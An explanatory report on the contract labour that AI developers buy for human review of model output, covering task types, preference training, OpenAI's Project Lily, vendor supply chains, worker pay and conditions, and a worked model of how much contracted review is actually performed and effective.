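# Contract labour for AI oversight: how much human review is bought and how much is done

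## What human reviewers do for AI developers, and who supplies them

Human review in artificial intelligence (AI) development is the work of people who write, compare, grade or check a model's output. Developers such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic use it mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next word from a vast body of text. This makes it fluent but does not teach it which of several possible answers a user would find helpful, or which requests it should refuse. Chalkidis (2025) notes in *Decoding Alignment* that developers cannot express these goals as an exact formula, so they need people to judge the quality of answers.

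Much of that judgement comes from outside the company. Vendors are firms that supply AI developers with data workers or their finished work. Data workers are paid, usually through a vendor, to produce, label, compare or check data for AI systems. A data worker who judges a model's output or another worker's submission is a reviewer. A developer may sign a contract for a few hundred reviewers or mention human review in a safety report, but how much careful work it gets depends first on what the reviewers have to do and on the firms between them and the developer.

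### The kinds of task

During training, human reviewers write answers and give ratings, and the developer adjusts the model to fit this data. Once a model is in use, reviewers read its conversations with users and decide whether something went wrong and who should act on it. A careless rating in training can affect answers the reviewer never saw, while a careless reading of a live conversation leaves a fault in that conversation undetected.

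In the most laborious kind of training work, a person writes the answer the model should have given. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour for answering doctoral-level questions. One question was about laboratory methods for testing variants in regulatory DNA. An answer took about two hours on average, according to a participant, so each answer paid around $200. OpenAI used the answers to help its models handle similar questions from customers.

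In a preference comparison, the reviewer sees two or more answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Choosing takes less time than writing an answer, and people can often recognise a better answer that they could not have written themselves. The classic training method for chatbots relies mostly on these comparisons.

Grading against a rubric falls between the two in effort. A rubric is a checklist of what a good answer must contain, and someone has to write it first. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project of Mercor, a vendor in San Francisco. Several hundred people on the project invented prompts that a user might type, wrote the ideal reply to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made the reply ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then checked it. According to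 the report, models have improved at programming by trial and error because a computer can automatically test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers have paid professionals billions of dollars to spell out what good work in their field looks like.

Applying a finished rubric is more routine. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, followed a worker named Partika on Outlier, a platform run by the vendor Scale AI. She works mostly in 30-minute blocks, reading real, anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI or ChatGPT and scoring the replies. For a cover letter, she would check that it drew on the experience in the job description, was grammatical and had the right tone. The chats also covered literature, mathematics and health, where a grader needs to know the subject as well as the rubric.

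In adversarial testing, or red teaming, a person tries to make the model misbehave, for example by coaxing it into giving instructions for a poison. Developers do this before a release to find weaknesses, and they can also train the model on the failures. Workers who sued Scale AI in the United States described having to converse with a chatbot on topics such as how to murder someone, according to an article by the news agency AFP that the sociologist Casilli reproduces in *New Report by AFP*. Scale AI replied that it always warns workers about such topics in advance and that they can stop a task at any time. Being able to stop protects workers, but it also means that the number of tests assigned can be higher than the number finished.

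Reviewers may score ordinary chats so that the next version of the model replies better, or examine chats that software has flagged because the user seems to be planning violence. One job can include both kinds of work. In 2024, Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, took what she expected to be a writing job and found herself rating and moderating AI output, some of it meeting notes and chats summarised by Google's Gemini. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints the Guardian investigation that includes her account.

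### From a comparison to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's preferences to train a model. In Chalkidis's account, the development team sets the goals, decides what form the feedback will take, and recruits annotators in-house or through a vendor. The team may then discard some of the ratings, for instance because an answer was too long or broke a policy. It usually uses the rest to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score.

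Developers commonly fit that model with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where e is the constant 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters. With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of one point for A raises it to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it, over many thousands of recorded choices, until the choices that people actually made come out as likely as possible.

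The developer then has the chatbot answer new prompts, scores each answer with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more frequent, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Because the reward model stands in for the reviewers, no person reads these answers, and a limited number of human choices shapes far more replies. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

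The formula places every answer on one scale, which all reviewers are assumed to share. If half of them prefer a short answer and the other half prefer a thorough one, the fitted gap between the two answers is close to zero. It would also be close to zero if the answers were equally good or if everybody had clicked at random, so the choices alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

Chalkidis describes a growing reliance on feedback that models generate from a set of written principles, but developers still buy human ratings in quantity. One recent case shows in detail what they buy.

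### Project Lily

Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI under the internal name Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology outlet 404 Media on 14 September 2026, revealed the project and drew on instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and actual user prompts. Nearly everything known about the project comes from this one investigation, which other outlets relayed. OpenAI responded to it and described some of the safeguards, so the existence of the review is not in dispute.

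A contractor opens a dashboard and picks a task. They read the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, sometimes one the user had asked ChatGPT to keep private. They write a summary of what the user seems to want, then rate and criticise a set of ChatGPT replies. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* gives the scale as one to seven. The dashboard shows no username, but it sometimes shows a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which covers what the person has used ChatGPT for before and, in some cases, where they may live.

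Project Lily's reviewers score replies mostly on manner. They check whether a reply answers the question, and mark it down for flattery, condescension, emojis and stock chatbot phrasing. ChatGPT also must not pose as a person. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives an example in which ChatGPT may say it found some information but may not speak "as a chef". Reviewers flag obvious errors but don't otherwise assess factual accuracy, so a reply could score highly and still be wrong.

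Lily is also separate from OpenAI's safety review, in which the company examines chats after detecting that a user plans to hurt somebody. Lily's contractors have instructions to pass a task on for someone else to decide if they come across a possible safety problem or personal information. The hundreds of people who read ChatGPT conversations are therefore mostly helping to shape a model, and safety monitoring is a small part of their work.

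The contractors do not work for OpenAI directly. A recruitment firm, Crossing Hurdles, finds at least some of them, and Mercor handles the payment. Katya also came through Crossing Hurdles, whose LinkedIn advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to a Mercor page. For Lily, the only pay figure is for one contractor, at more than $50 an hour. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language summary, adds that this person lives in North America, so the figure may not hold elsewhere. One reviewer called the work "very rote", and the guidelines change often and sometimes contradict each other. Such guidelines affect quality as well as comfort, because two careful reviewers who follow different versions of a rule will give different scores.

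OpenAI's account of how it protects users relies largely on Privacy Filter, a model that detects and masks personally identifiable information. OpenAI has released the model publicly and told Cox that conversations pass through a version of it before contractors see them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tackles a bad habit people have when interacting with AI* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the filter caught 98.04% of the personal details in a benchmark, and 94.04% of what it masked was personal. At that rate, about 20 in every thousand personal details would get through. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* reports that OpenAI uses a specially tuned version in its own work, so this rate does not apply directly to Lily. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references, especially in short texts. The memory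 summaries may also identify a person through the combination of their location and interests, even when every name has been removed.

OpenAI uses chats from the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT to improve its models unless the user turns this setting off, which does not withdraw earlier chats. The setting is off by default for business and education accounts. *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026) notes that OpenAI's policy allows "trusted service providers" to see user content for this purpose. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models, and said it does so only for users who have turned on a setting that allows it.

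### From the developer to the worker

Project Lily's labour supply chain has four tiers. OpenAI defines the task, Mercor handles contracts and payments, Crossing Hurdles brings in applicants, and the contractor does the reading. Other chains are longer. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens, so workers with a grievance may have to pursue firms that have no physical office.

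People at each tier see a different part of the job. Workers see the prompt and the guidelines but often do not know whose model they are reviewing. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client". Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites an investigation in which Kenyan labellers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned the platform. Reviewers in that position cannot tell what consequences an error would have, or whether the answer they are reviewing will be used to train a model or to test one. Non-disclosure agreements also keep many of them from describing the work to outsiders.

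The vendor knows more about the worker than the developer does. Mercor had Katya install monitoring software, and a security breach there exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. A vendor with such software can tell who was logged in and for how long, but may not learn what the developer did with the ratings or whether the model improved. The developer has the model and the results, but when it buys finished ratings, the vendor may keep the records of who produced them and how. Some developers monitor the vendor's workers directly. At the outsourcing firm Sama in Nairobi, Meta's own tracking system recorded workers' productivity and bathroom breaks, a former employee told Arends.

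Few outsiders can see the whole supply chain. The most systematic attempt to map it is Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published in March 2026 by SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational corporations. The report draws on press reports, union statements and company publications. Crunchbase, a business database, lists almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 companies as suppliers of human data work. Amazon appears to work with 18, and Google and Microsoft with 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the work is done in poorer countries.

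These are minimum figures. Silva calls the map likely incomplete, and in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used. The count of 30 also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main buyers of expert review. The figures show how widely the supply is spread across firms but not how much review is bought, since a developer with 18 vendors may buy less than one with three.

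The vendors differ in how they hire people. Outsourcing firms such as Sama, Appen and TELUS Digital typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service to a client. Sama's workers checked in biometrically at an office and worked a night shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Task platforms such as Outlier and Remotasks, both part of Scale AI, keep a large online pool of independent contractors. Such platforms generally pay by the task, and many pay only if the client accepts the result. Brokers of experts, such as Mercor, Surge AI and micro1, recruit people with professional qualifications for one project at a time, often after a video interview with an AI avatar.

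These types overlap. SOMO classes Mercor as a task platform, and Bianet classes Outlier as a broker. Surge AI also runs its own platform, DataAnnotation. Reported pay varies as widely within the types as between them.

| Vendor | Position of the worker | Reported pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, Nairobi | Employee on shifts | 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) a month before tax | Arends |
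| Remotasks | Independent contractor | About one US cent for tasks that can take hours | Casilli |
| Outlier, specialists | Independent contractor | $30 to $50 an hour in listings | Casilli |
| Outlier, one general reviewer | Independent contractor | $17 to $20 an hour on most projects | Nieman Lab |
| Mercor, Project Lily | Contractor on one project | More than $50 an hour | IBTimes Australia |

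Several of these figures come from a single worker, and Scale AI disputes this account of its platforms, saying its rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Anthropic, a customer of Surge AI, told AFP that it requires data labellers to be paid at least $16 an hour.

A developer can also buy this labour without negotiating with a vendor. Amazon has run the task platform Mechanical Turk since 2005, and since 2020 its cloud customers have been able to add human review to their software through a service called Augmented AI. Amazon advertises more than 500,000 contractors, available around the clock, and recommends outside vendors as an alternative. According to Silva, Amazon screens those vendors for cybersecurity and signed non-disclosure agreements, but there is no sign that it checks working conditions.

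### Why developers buy this labour

The most obvious reason to use contractors is speed. After Katya's first project collapsed, Mercor offered her another on a Sunday evening. Her Zoom induction began 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked that night until she had to sleep. A communications expert whom Bianet calls Victoria saw the workforce on her project triple soon after she joined. Some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document mentioned in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Hiring that many employees for a few weeks and then letting them go would be very expensive for any company.

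The range of subjects and languages that reviewers cover matters more as models improve. A model that already writes competent English gains little from a casual reader's opinion, and judging its answers on chemistry requires a chemist. Outlier has advertised for biologists, for speakers of Malay and for people who can discuss computer code in Spanish. A developer may need a given specialist for a fortnight, and a vendor with many clients can then move that person to another project.

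Cost is a strong motive for contracting out routine work and a weaker one for expert work. Much of the labour is done where wages are low. Surveys by Fairwork, a project of the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB research centre in Berlin, found that platform workers in the Global South have substantially worse conditions even when they do the same tasks for the same client at least as well. Buyers with several contracts can also make vendors compete with each other. In SOMO's examples, a single client accounted for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, which makes it hard for the vendor to refuse a lower price or a tighter deadline. Low wages cannot explain contracting out a project that pays $100 an hour, where the developer saves by not paying salaries between projects.

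Buying from a vendor also distances the developer from workers' legal claims. Almost 250 people lost their jobs in September 2025 at GlobalLogic, a subcontractor that helped to train Gemini, after several had complained about pay and conditions. A Google spokesman told AFP that GlobalLogic, "as the employer", was responsible for them. Meta has used a similar argument about Kenyan workers. Contractors sued the vendor Scale AI over their employment status, unpaid waiting time and exposure to disturbing material, and Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million. Such cases show that this distance is useful to developers, but they do not prove that developers outsource in order to gain it. Google points out that it imposes a code of conduct on its suppliers and audits them.

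The arrangement gives the developer less control. It depends on the vendor to find the right people and supervise them, and on the workers to do the judging themselves. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that vendors have dismissed contractors for handing the job to a chatbot.

### How quickly capacity comes and goes

Even a standing workforce can lose its work suddenly, as Meta's break with Sama shows. Sama, an outsourcing firm from San Francisco, employed people in Nairobi who trained Meta's AI systems, including the one in its Ray-Ban glasses. In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the glasses captured intimate recordings. A worker whom Arends calls Grace said that Meta cleared all the queues around midnight on the day of publication and no more tasks came through. On 16 April Sama announced that it was making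 Grace and more than 1,000 colleagues redundant, after Meta gave notice that it was ending the engagement.

The workforce formally ceased to exist on 16 April, but the work had stopped, at least for a time, one night in February. Between those dates Sama still had over a thousand trained staff, so its headcount would not have shown the stoppage. Grace is the only source for the detail about the queues and for the link to the newspaper report, which she says came from Sama. Neither Sama nor Meta replied to Arends before publication. Sama itself announced the redundancies in a press release.

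Sama's workers used Meta's software for everything except timekeeping, so Meta could empty their queues overnight. Other buyers have left vendors nearly as suddenly. In 2024, Google ended a contract that provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, a year after US workers on the project had secured a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google cited efficiency and moved the work to new suppliers. Appen cut at least 100 direct employees, and the number of independent contributors who lost work is unknown. Several clients, including Google, left Scale AI in 2025 when Meta bought a large stake in it, and Meta stopped working with Mercor in April 2026 after the data breach.

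Projects end far more often than contracts do, and those run by brokers are the least stable. Katya worked on her first project for two days before it was paused and then cancelled. The screenwriter Fowler, in an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), counted seven projects on four platforms that took her on and then dropped her between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give "as much notice as possible". Each time a project ends this way, the developer loses reviewers who had just learned its guidelines, and the next project starts with new ones.

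Mercor, the largest broker, has kept growing despite all this. Its revenue reached an annual rate of about $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier, according to Bianet. On 10 November it announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year before, as CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports. Nvidia, one of the five buyers in SOMO's count, took part and now owns a share of Mercor. Mercor also wants to test AI agents for ordinary businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, citing two people with knowledge of the plan, reports that the company hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers from a planned office in Asia.

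Mercor now claims to have more than five million experts in its network, a figure that TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* repeats. A month earlier, 凤凰网 reported the company's estimate that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a given week, which is less than 1% of the claimed network.

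## Contracted, performed and effective review

Mercor's figures for its network and weekly workforce are headcounts, which don't measure the amount of review. That amount depends on how long people work, how much of that time they spend judging, how many items they get through and how many faults they notice. At each of these steps, a developer can lose part of the review it paid for.

### Three measures of capacity

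Nominal capacity is the amount of review that a contract, a headcount or a public statement implies. Calculating it means assuming that reviewers work every contracted hour at the expected pace.

Performed capacity is the amount of review work that reviewers carry out, whatever its quality. It includes reviews where the reviewer reads an answer and misjudges it, but not time spent in front of an empty queue, even if the vendor pays for that time.

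Effective capacity is the part of performed review that an eligible person does using their own judgement and well enough to catch the faults it is meant to catch. An eligible person has the knowledge the task requires and is the person the vendor approved, not somebody using a borrowed account. A reviewer who hands the job to a chatbot or copies a colleague's answer is not using their own judgement.

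Headcount and utilisation are more familiar measures that are easy to mistake for these. Headcount is the number of people a vendor has hired. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that they have no set hours, with some logging 10 hours a week and others 40 or more. If all of them worked in the same week, the same headcount would supply 300,000 hours at 10 hours each or 1.2 million at 40. Utilisation is the share of paid time that workers spend on tasks, and it can be 100% for somebody who clicks through answers without reading them.

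Coverage is the share of a stated set of AI outputs that a person has read. It depends on the size of that set as much as on the reviewers, so 100,000 reviews could cover 10% of one product's conversations and 0.1% of another's. Accuracy is the share of a reviewer's judgements that are right. A reviewer can miss most of the faults and still have very high accuracy, because most items have no faults.

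### What a contract counts

Contracts between developers and vendors are seldom public, so the best clue to how they measure review is how vendors pay and track their workers. Developers probably buy review by the hour, the task, the accepted item or the number of people available. A vendor can supply the full contracted amount of any of these without carrying out the review.

Hours are the simplest measure of review to count, but they can include other work. Mercor's monitoring software checks that contractors are working during billable hours, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. That work can include reading updated guidelines or waiting for advice. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Fowler recalls queueing on a 24-hour Zoom call to talk through a task with a reviewer.

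Logged hours can also understate the time worked. *你可能會是下個目標*, a reposted magazine feature based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, follows Chris, a television producer who worked for Mercor. The tracker, Insightful, recorded his activity to the second, and his pay could be cut for time it classed as unproductive. If he stopped typing for a few minutes, he got a prompt asking whether he had been working, although a person reading a long answer carefully may type nothing for longer than that. Afraid of losing the job, Chris switched the tracker off while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when he ran over the target time. The logged hours would therefore have made him look faster to the client than he was.

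Under a contract for tasks, the unit by which task platforms generally pay their workers, the buyer does not pay for idle time, but a finished task may contain very little review. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* includes an account from a worker at the vendor Telus who checked YouTube videos for rule violations. A video could last three hours, but the worker had five minutes to approve it and was not paid for any extra time. Five minutes is less than 3% of a three-hour video, but the task would still be logged as one completed review.

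Accepted items are the safest unit to count when the check on them is good, but when it is poor, reviewers learn to satisfy the checker. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that someone without that expertise marked their answer down. Managers then advised producing more work to raise the average, because appeals took too much labour. In a separate account of adversarial testing at Outlier, workers had two-hour slots and earned nothing if the model had not misbehaved by the end. Failed attacks are useful evidence that a model is hard to break, and a developer that counts only successful ones cannot work out how often attacks succeed.

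The number of people available is the loosest unit, since a vendor can meet it with a list of names. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. A senior employee of a major data company explained in *你可能會是下個目標* that vendors generally avoid making promises to workers, and workers without a promise of work have little reason to keep their time free.

A developer can close some of these gaps by counting both the hours reviewers work and the items they review, though these counts don't measure the quality of the judgements. Many hours spent on few items suggest waiting or difficult material, while a high count in a short time suggests haste.

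### Capacity as a product

Effective capacity is a chain of factors multiplied together:

E = H × s × u × r × e × c

- H is the number of contracted hours.
- s is the share of those hours that the vendor staffs.
- u is the share of paid time that workers spend on tasks.
- r is the number of items a worker reviews per hour on task.
- e is the share of reviews done by an eligible person using their own judgement.
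- c is the share of faults that such a person catches.

The first four factors give performed capacity, and all six give E, the number of reviews in which the reviewer would catch a fault if the item had one. Multiplying E by the share of items that are faulty gives the number of faults a developer can expect the reviewers to catch.

Suppose a developer contracts for 10,000 hours of review at 12 items an hour, a nominal capacity of 120,000 reviews. The vendor staffs 90% of the hours, and its workers spend 85% of their paid time on tasks, which leaves 91,800 performed reviews. Eligible people using their own judgement do 90% of these, or 82,620. If 1% of items are faulty, those reviews cover about 826 faulty items. Reviewers catch 70% of them, or about 578, whereas someone who read only the contract might expect them to catch 1,200.

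Together, the factors in the example remove more than half of the nominal capacity, though none looks alarming on its own. Because the factors multiply, a 10% cut in any one of them lowers the result by 10%. The lowest factor offers the largest possible gain. Catching every fault would add 248 to the 578, while keeping workers on task all the time would add 102, and perfect staffing or perfect eligibility would add only 64 each.

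Other assumptions change the order. Each invented case below alters one factor and keeps the rest of the example as it was.

| Invented case | Factor changed | Reviews performed | Eligible and independent | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | None | 91,800 | 82,620 | 578 |
| Queues often run dry | Time on task falls to 40% | 43,200 | 38,880 | 272 |
| Many reviewers use chatbots | Eligible, independent share falls to 40% | 91,800 | 36,720 | 257 |
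| Reviewers are rushed or tired | Share of faults caught falls to 30% | 91,800 | 82,620 | 248 |
| Specialists are hard to find | Share of hours staffed falls to 30% | 30,600 | 27,540 | 193 |

The shortage of specialists does the most damage here, but the developer would notice it at once from the low number of reviews. Chatbot use and haste don't change the number of performed reviews, which stays at 91,800, so a buyer who checks only hours and tasks would see no difference from the original example, even though the reviewers catch fewer than half as many faults.

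Changing one factor often changes another, and pace is the clearest case. Suppose the vendor cuts the time per item from five minutes to two and a half, so that workers review 24 items an hour instead of 12, and the share of faults caught drops from 70% to 40%. The total caught rises from 578 to about 661, because reviewers see twice as many items. The number missed also rises, from 248 to about 991, and all of those faults are in items that a person has supposedly checked. If nobody would otherwise have read the extra items, the faster pace brings some gain. If the batch stays at its original size, the developer saves hours but catches only about 330 faults instead of 578.

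The product also excludes reviews by ineligible people or chatbots, although these may catch some faults. At a catch rate of 40%, the 9,180 excluded reviews in the example would find another 37. The product doesn't count false alarms either. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the sound items, they raise about 4,090 false alarms alongside 578 real catches, and somebody has to sort through them.

Preference comparisons need a different last factor, because both answers may be free of faults. For these, c can be the share of cases in which the reviewer recognises the better answer. That share can be lower than the share of correct picks, because a random click is right half the time. For example, a reviewer who picks the better answer in 70% of cases may recognise it in only 40% and guess in the other 60%, getting half of those right.

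### Time lost to waiting and training

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives the fullest figures on lost time in the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), published it with TechEquity, an advocacy group that studies the technology industry. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

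The respondents to TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* chose to take part. The organisers tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through workers' networks. It was open to adults in the United States who had done data work for AI within the previous six months, and one of its stated aims was to support worker organisations that were trying to build power. When the results came out, the union's president called on data workers to join its fight (Alphabet Workers Union, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers*, 2025).

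People with a grievance had more reason than contented workers to fill in such a form. Partnership on AI, a research body, decided against recruiting through unions for its own study, partly because it doubted that participants in the high-income country would be representative (Partnership on AI, *Appendix 2*). Some bias may run the other way, since anyone who had quit the work more than six months earlier could not take part. The sample is also small, given that union members tried to reach about 1,800 workers at GlobalLogic alone with a separate survey in January 2025 (The Nation, 2025). In a random sample of 160, a result of 66% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, but that margin does not account for respondents choosing to take part.

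Some of the published percentages are also inconsistent. In the summary, 87% of respondents regularly get tasks without adequate training, but the detailed answers add up to 83%. The survey is therefore good evidence that certain practices exist at a range of vendors and of how those practices work, but it cannot establish how common they are among all data workers. It also did not measure errors.

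AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that 85% of the respondents had to be on call when there were no tasks. Each week, 66% spent at least three hours at their computers waiting for work, including 26% who spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay for that time. Fortune (2024) published a similar account by a Google Search rater in Oklahoma, who could spend hours unpaid before a task appeared and could not know how many more would follow.

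Paid waiting reduces the hours available for tasks. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week, so three hours of paid waiting would leave 90% of that time for tasks, and eight hours would leave 72%. The 85% in the invented example falls between the two. Most respondents' waiting was unpaid, which does not reduce the hours the developer has bought. Workers lose that time without pay, and the number of people on call suggests that more work is being done than actually is.

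*Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) uses the term invisible work for the unpaid time that workers spend around their paid tasks, including training and looking for tasks. In the union survey, 26% of respondents received no pay for training. The share was 56% among independent contractors and 10% among full-time employees. For the tests that qualify a worker for a project, 53% of respondents received no pay. A worker can pass such a test and still get no tasks, so a vendor's list of qualified reviewers can include people who have done no reviews.

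Poor instructions waste time that training should save. A fact checker in Florida said the instructions were revised three or four times in quick succession and hundreds of hours were lost, paid and unpaid. The worker guessed, from experience alone, that poor instructions caused 75% of bad work.

Suspensions take trained people out of the workforce. Of the respondents, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid while suspended. A former Outlier worker lost access for three months after a notice about community guidelines, and stayed on the company's books but could not review until a manager intervened. The worker concluded that an automated flag had caused the suspension.

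A survey of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review, found milder opinions, with one in five calling the platform somewhat or very unfair. But unpaid time spent looking for work was strongly associated with workers' satisfaction, which supports the union's emphasis on waiting.

### Shorter time limits and larger workforces

Vendors often set an average estimated time for a task, and 69% of respondents to the union survey had to meet one. More than half of this group felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for that reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so every week. Skipping may protect accuracy, but it probably means that the hardest tasks keep getting passed on and that most of the tasks completed each day are easy ones.

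Tight time limits predate the current expert projects. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, raters sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge an answer, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. The Oklahoma rater had a few minutes for each search result and thought that wasn't enough time to do the job right.

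Time limits can also shrink during a project. A retail expert in *你可能會是下個目標* had to invent business-dashboard requests that a model would get wrong. Her target fell from eight hours a task to five, then three and a half. The last target implied 2.3 times as much work per hour as the first, but she had switched off the time tracker and started asking chatbots for help. Katya's third project was nearly identical to her first, but she had to do the harder version of the task in the same time for $8 an hour less. Nearly every Mercor worker interviewed for the feature described demands that grew while time and pay fell.

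Changes to a project can cause this without greed. A developer often pauses a project to see how the first batch of data affects its model, then asks for something slightly different. If the new tasks take longer, the price the vendor quoted is too low, and the vendor cuts pay or tries to get people to work faster. Competition for contracts adds to the pressure. A contractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the person in charge had warned workers to speed up or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project.

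The work can slow down even when the rules stay the same. One linguist wrote three or four rubrics a week for questions that models could not answer. By late 2025 the models had improved so much that he finished one a week at best. A contract based on his earlier pace would have overstated his output by a factor of three or four.

Vendors also add workers until there are too few tasks for them all. Victoria, the communications expert whose project tripled its workforce, told Bianet that the client had cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Tasks disappeared within seconds of being posted. Her billed hours fell from 20 a week to three in total over her last two weeks. Tripling the workforce would by itself have reduced her 40 hours in a fortnight to about 13, so either the number of tasks also fell or quicker workers took more than an equal share. Victoria believed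 that the client wanted no task to wait for a worker, but hers is the only account of that project.

Katya's second project followed the same pattern. Managers announced on Slack that tasks would arrive in half an hour, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. Workers competing this way have a reason to start and finish quickly, whatever the official time limit. Adding workers can therefore lower the share of faults caught without increasing the number of reviews.

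A change of project can leave thousands of contracted workers unsure what to do. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It then invited them to do the same work under another name for $16 an hour. The new project had no team leads or help channel, and a designer called Lindsay described workers asking whether they could start or had to repeat their assessments.

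Some vendors may lose most of their recruits within weeks. Ephantus, who works at Mindrift, a platform for AI trainers, told the Pulitzer Center that most people there receive no pay for their first month. He said that perhaps 10 out of 100 stay, and that the company then asks for another 100. Mindrift confirmed that it has a referral programme. If his rough estimate is right, 200 recruits would yield about 20 working reviewers.

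### The case for spare workers

Vendors have a reasonable argument for keeping more people than they need on an average day, because demand arrives in bursts with little notice. Developers may not know exactly what data they want, or may be comparing prices from several vendors. A purchase can fall through after a vendor has trained a thousand people, as the senior employee in *你可能會是下個目標* complained. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said that project work can extend, pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

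Simple queueing theory supports part of this case. In the standard model of one reviewer with tasks arriving at random, the average wait before a task gets attention is

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × average task length

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that tasks fill. With five-minute tasks, an item waits about 5 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 45 minutes at 90%, and 95 minutes at 95%. Larger teams have shorter waits, but the wait still climbs steeply as spare time runs out. A developer that needs someone to read an urgent safety report within minutes has to accept that its reviewers will often be idle. The argument is weaker for training data, since a batch of ratings can usually wait until the next day.

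An unpaid reserve is also less dependable than a paid one. In the union survey, 37% of respondents had one other job and 18% had two or more, so some would be busy elsewhere when a surge came. Those who return after several weeks may first have to learn new guidelines. Vendors still have little reason to keep the reserve small, because independent contractors cost them almost nothing while they wait for work. The need for a reserve also does not justify cutting the time for each task, which happened on Victoria's project.

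### Hard cases

An idle worker on call adds to nominal capacity but performs no review. If the contract pays for readiness, this is not a failing, and the right test is how soon the worker starts once an item arrives. But a developer should not count idle hours as human review. After Meta emptied the queues at Sama in Nairobi, the night shift could have been fully staffed and ready without anyone reviewing anything.

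When two people review the same item, they perform two reviews but cover one item. If each catches 70% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91%. In the invented example, the 82,620 eligible reviews could cover 41,310 items twice. The reviewers would then catch about 376 faults, compared with 578 under single review, but they would miss 9% of the faults in the items they read instead of 30%. Double review makes sense when a missed fault would do serious harm. The benefit shrinks if both reviewers overlook the same difficult faults, and disappears if the second copies the first.

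If 1% of items are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. Their approvals count as performed reviews, but their effective capacity is zero because they catch no faults. Such a reviewer is hard to identify from the record alone, since a careful reviewer who catches 70% of faults and raises no false alarms still has about an even chance of approving 100 items in a row. That chance falls to about 3% for 500 items, so a run that long is suspicious. Mixing in items with known faults exposes the problem much sooner.

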